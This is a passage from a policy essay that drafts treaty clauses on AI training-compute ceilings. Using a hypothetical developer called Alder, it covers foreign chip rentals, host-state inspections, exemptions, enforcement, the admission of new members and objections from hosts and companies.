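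The parties also have to agree on how to count operations when a developer uses a shorter number format. Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Alder's total could double if it switched to 8-bit operations. Developers might call this unfair, since shorter operations are less precise, but the rule leaves them no reason to choose a format just to lower their count.

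### Contracts, providers and hosts

> **6.** Before using chips abroad, a covered person registers the provider, location, number and type of chips, dates and purpose. The covered person reports any switch to training in advance.

> **7.** Each rental contract must allow the provider to confirm these facts to State A and to a body that the partners choose.

> **8.** Covered persons may use large clusters only in approved host states. These states record large rentals and admit the partners' inspectors, whether or not they have joined the treaty.

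A register that members updated every 90 days would record each of Alder's 100-day rentals at least once. But ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia could reach the ceiling in 36 days, between two updates. State A should therefore register each contract before anyone uses the chips. The duty to report a switch to training comes from the American remote access rule.

With the provider's consent, the register doesn't rest on Alder's statements alone, because the provider can confirm the number of chips and the dates without opening Alder's files. Consent should remove a duty of confidentiality the provider owes Alder, but it doesn't override a law such as France's blocking statute. If the provider is in a country with such a law, the host would have to allow the disclosure in its agreement with the partners.

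Scher and colleagues give a precedent for approving a host that hasn't joined. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A host could accept inspections of Alder's clusters in the same way, without limiting its own companies. A host shouldn't get approval if it has promised another government to keep inspectors out of a large data center.

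### Small users and existing contracts

> **9.** The duties in clauses 6 to 8 do not apply to a person that, together with the companies it controls, uses less than 10^24 FLOP of foreign compute a year.

The exemption threshold is 1% of the ceiling, the same proportion that Seferis and Fist suggest for reporting individual jobs. It equals about 80 H100s running all year at 40% utilization, which would cost about $1.4 million. Reporting would be a small burden for a company that spends more than this. Because the exemption applies to a whole group of companies, Alder couldn't use it by dividing a large order among subsidiaries. It would need about a hundred unrelated proxies to reach the ceiling in a year.

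> **10.** Contracts signed before State A announces the pledge may continue. Covered persons must register them within 90 days and obtain the provider's consent within a year. Training under these contracts counts toward the ceiling from the first day of the pledge, and so does compute already used on an unfinished model.

Some companies have reserved foreign capacity for five to seven years. If State A exempted these contracts altogether, a seven-year contract for one of Alder's clusters would supply about 10^27 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. Canceling them might leave Alder owing the provider years of rent, and Alder would oppose the pledge. The clause lets Alder keep the chips but requires notice for large runs on them.

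The cutoff is the date of the announcement, because Alder would otherwise have time to sign new long contracts before the pledge took effect. An existing contract in a country that isn't an approved host is harder to handle. State A could let Alder use the chips rented under that contract to answer users' questions for two more years, but not to train models.

### When State A or Alder breaks the rules

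> **11.** State A has five days to answer a partner's question about a run. If it finds an undeclared run, it orders the run to stop, forbids any use or transfer of the weights, and reports what happened. The partners may suspend State A's access to shared chips until it has done so.

The five-day deadline comes from the draft treaty, as MIRI describes it. Under that draft, the treaty's governing council can then require extra monitoring or make a member give up AI hardware. For State A's pledge, a quick answer matters more than a harsh penalty, because a run on rented chips lasts weeks and partners can still stop it.

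Fines on companies should depend on the size of the run. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is less than 1% of what Alder's three clusters cost. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to freeze the weights may deter Alder more than either fine, because Alder would have paid $170 million for a model it couldn't use. But if Alder has already copied the weights to a country outside the treaty, State A can only punish Alder for disobeying the order.

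The pledge also needs a long notice period for withdrawal. The draft treaty requires 12 months. Alder could complete its three-cluster run in 300 days, so State A would have to keep enforcing the rules throughout the notice period.

### State A and Alder under three versions

Suppose State A chooses between three versions of the pledge. The place version covers training on State A's territory. The person version covers training by State A's public bodies, its citizens and companies registered there, but not by other companies they control. The combined version is the draft above. All three versions count the total compute used on one model, and each run in the table exceeds the ceiling.

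| Training run | Place | Person | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder trains at home | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A foreign company rents a cluster in State A | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Alder uses its three rented clusters abroad | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| The defense ministry trains in a private hub in Saudi Arabia | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Alder East, its foreign subsidiary, trains abroad | Missed | Missed | Covered |
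| Finch trains for Alder under a private contract | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A foreign laboratory trains, and Alder owns a third of it | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Alder moves abroad after the first cluster and finishes the run | Missed | Missed | Covered for a year |
| A foreign company trains a model, and Alder later buys access | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The place version would fail even if all three of Alder's hosts had joined the treaty and made the same promise, unless they shared their figures.

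Only the combined version covers Finch, but State A still has to find the private contract or the payment. With the laboratory, State A's problem may be getting the facts from two foreign shareholders. All three versions deliberately exclude the last run, because if buying access to a model counted as training it, every company in State A that used a foreign chatbot might have to give notice.

### What an entrant can show before it joins

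A joint AI project could make these clauses a condition of entry, but its members would still want evidence that the entrant meant to follow them. The entrant can provide some of that evidence before admission by passing the law, appointing the office that will run the register, and collecting its companies' foreign contracts. Each public body can sign a list of the chips it owns or rents, and the entrant can ask its main developers to reconcile the compute they have bought over the past two years with the models they have trained.

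The members can check a sample instead of every contract. Suppose the entrant declares 200 contracts and ten contain false chip counts. If members pick 30 at random and check the chip counts with the providers, they have about an 81% chance of finding at least one false count. Sampling can't reveal a contract the entrant left out, so members would also have to look for payments and chips that don't match any declared contract.

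Other things become clear only after admission, such as whether the entrant gives notice on time, keeps the register up to date and punishes even well-connected companies. Nobody can prove that an entrant has no hidden proxies. A clean first year is encouraging, but an entrant might postpone a secret run until its partners relax.

A trial period would help with the first of these uncertainties. MIRI outlines a path on which the United States and China share information about their hardware and notify each other of major runs before negotiating binding limits. An entrant could similarly spend a year as a candidate, giving notice of its major runs. The project could grant the entrant a tenth of its share of the chips on admission and the rest after another year in which its declarations matched the providers' records.

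*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organization that would concentrate most frontier compute in a small number of secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Because the members would control the chips, they could cut off an entrant that broke its promise much more easily than if they had shipped it the chips. But some frontier compute would remain elsewhere, and the entrant could rent it, so the organization would need a rule on foreign compute even if its own facilities were perfectly secure.

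### Objections from hosts, companies and smaller states

A host government may object that State A is regulating business on its soil. The draft limits this problem by imposing duties mainly on Alder. Foreign providers deal with State A only because their contracts with Alder allow it, and they can refuse Alder's business. The objection is stronger for the laboratory, where State A would demand information about a foreign company because Alder owns a third of it. State A should ask Alder for the information first and leave any inspection to the host government.

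Companies will complain about reporting the same run several times. Laws on AI models already overlap in this way. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and one trained with 2 × 10^26 may have to satisfy the EU, California and New York. Treaty members could accept a single notice and give each run a number, so that nobody mistakes one run at the jointly owned laboratory for three when three states report it. Their companies would still have to comply with laws outside the treaty.

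The burden would also fall unevenly. An American developer can find most of the chips it needs at home, while a company from a country with few data centers would have to register nearly all the chips it used. The approved-host rule could also steer customers away from such countries if they couldn't afford inspectors. Members could reduce the unfairness by requiring the same register for large clusters at home and by paying for inspections in poorer host states. Exempting poorer members' companies would be a mistake, because Alder could set up a company in one of those countries.

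Some companies may leave State A to escape the pledge. Clause 2 keeps them covered for a year, but it won't stop founders from choosing another country at the start. State A can make staying worthwhile by reserving shared chips and government contracts for companies that accept the rules. If a large developer left anyway, the partners would have to persuade its new home state to make a similar pledge.

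Commercial secrecy is probably the hardest objection to answer. Scher and colleagues would give officials supervised access to all of a run's training code and data, because their treaty requires approval of each run. State A has promised only notice, so it can ask for much less. Alder could register the exact contract with an independent body, which would tell the partners only that a run of between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP would start in a given quarter. But even that notice would help a rival plan its next release, and some of Alder's rivals may be based in the states that receive it.
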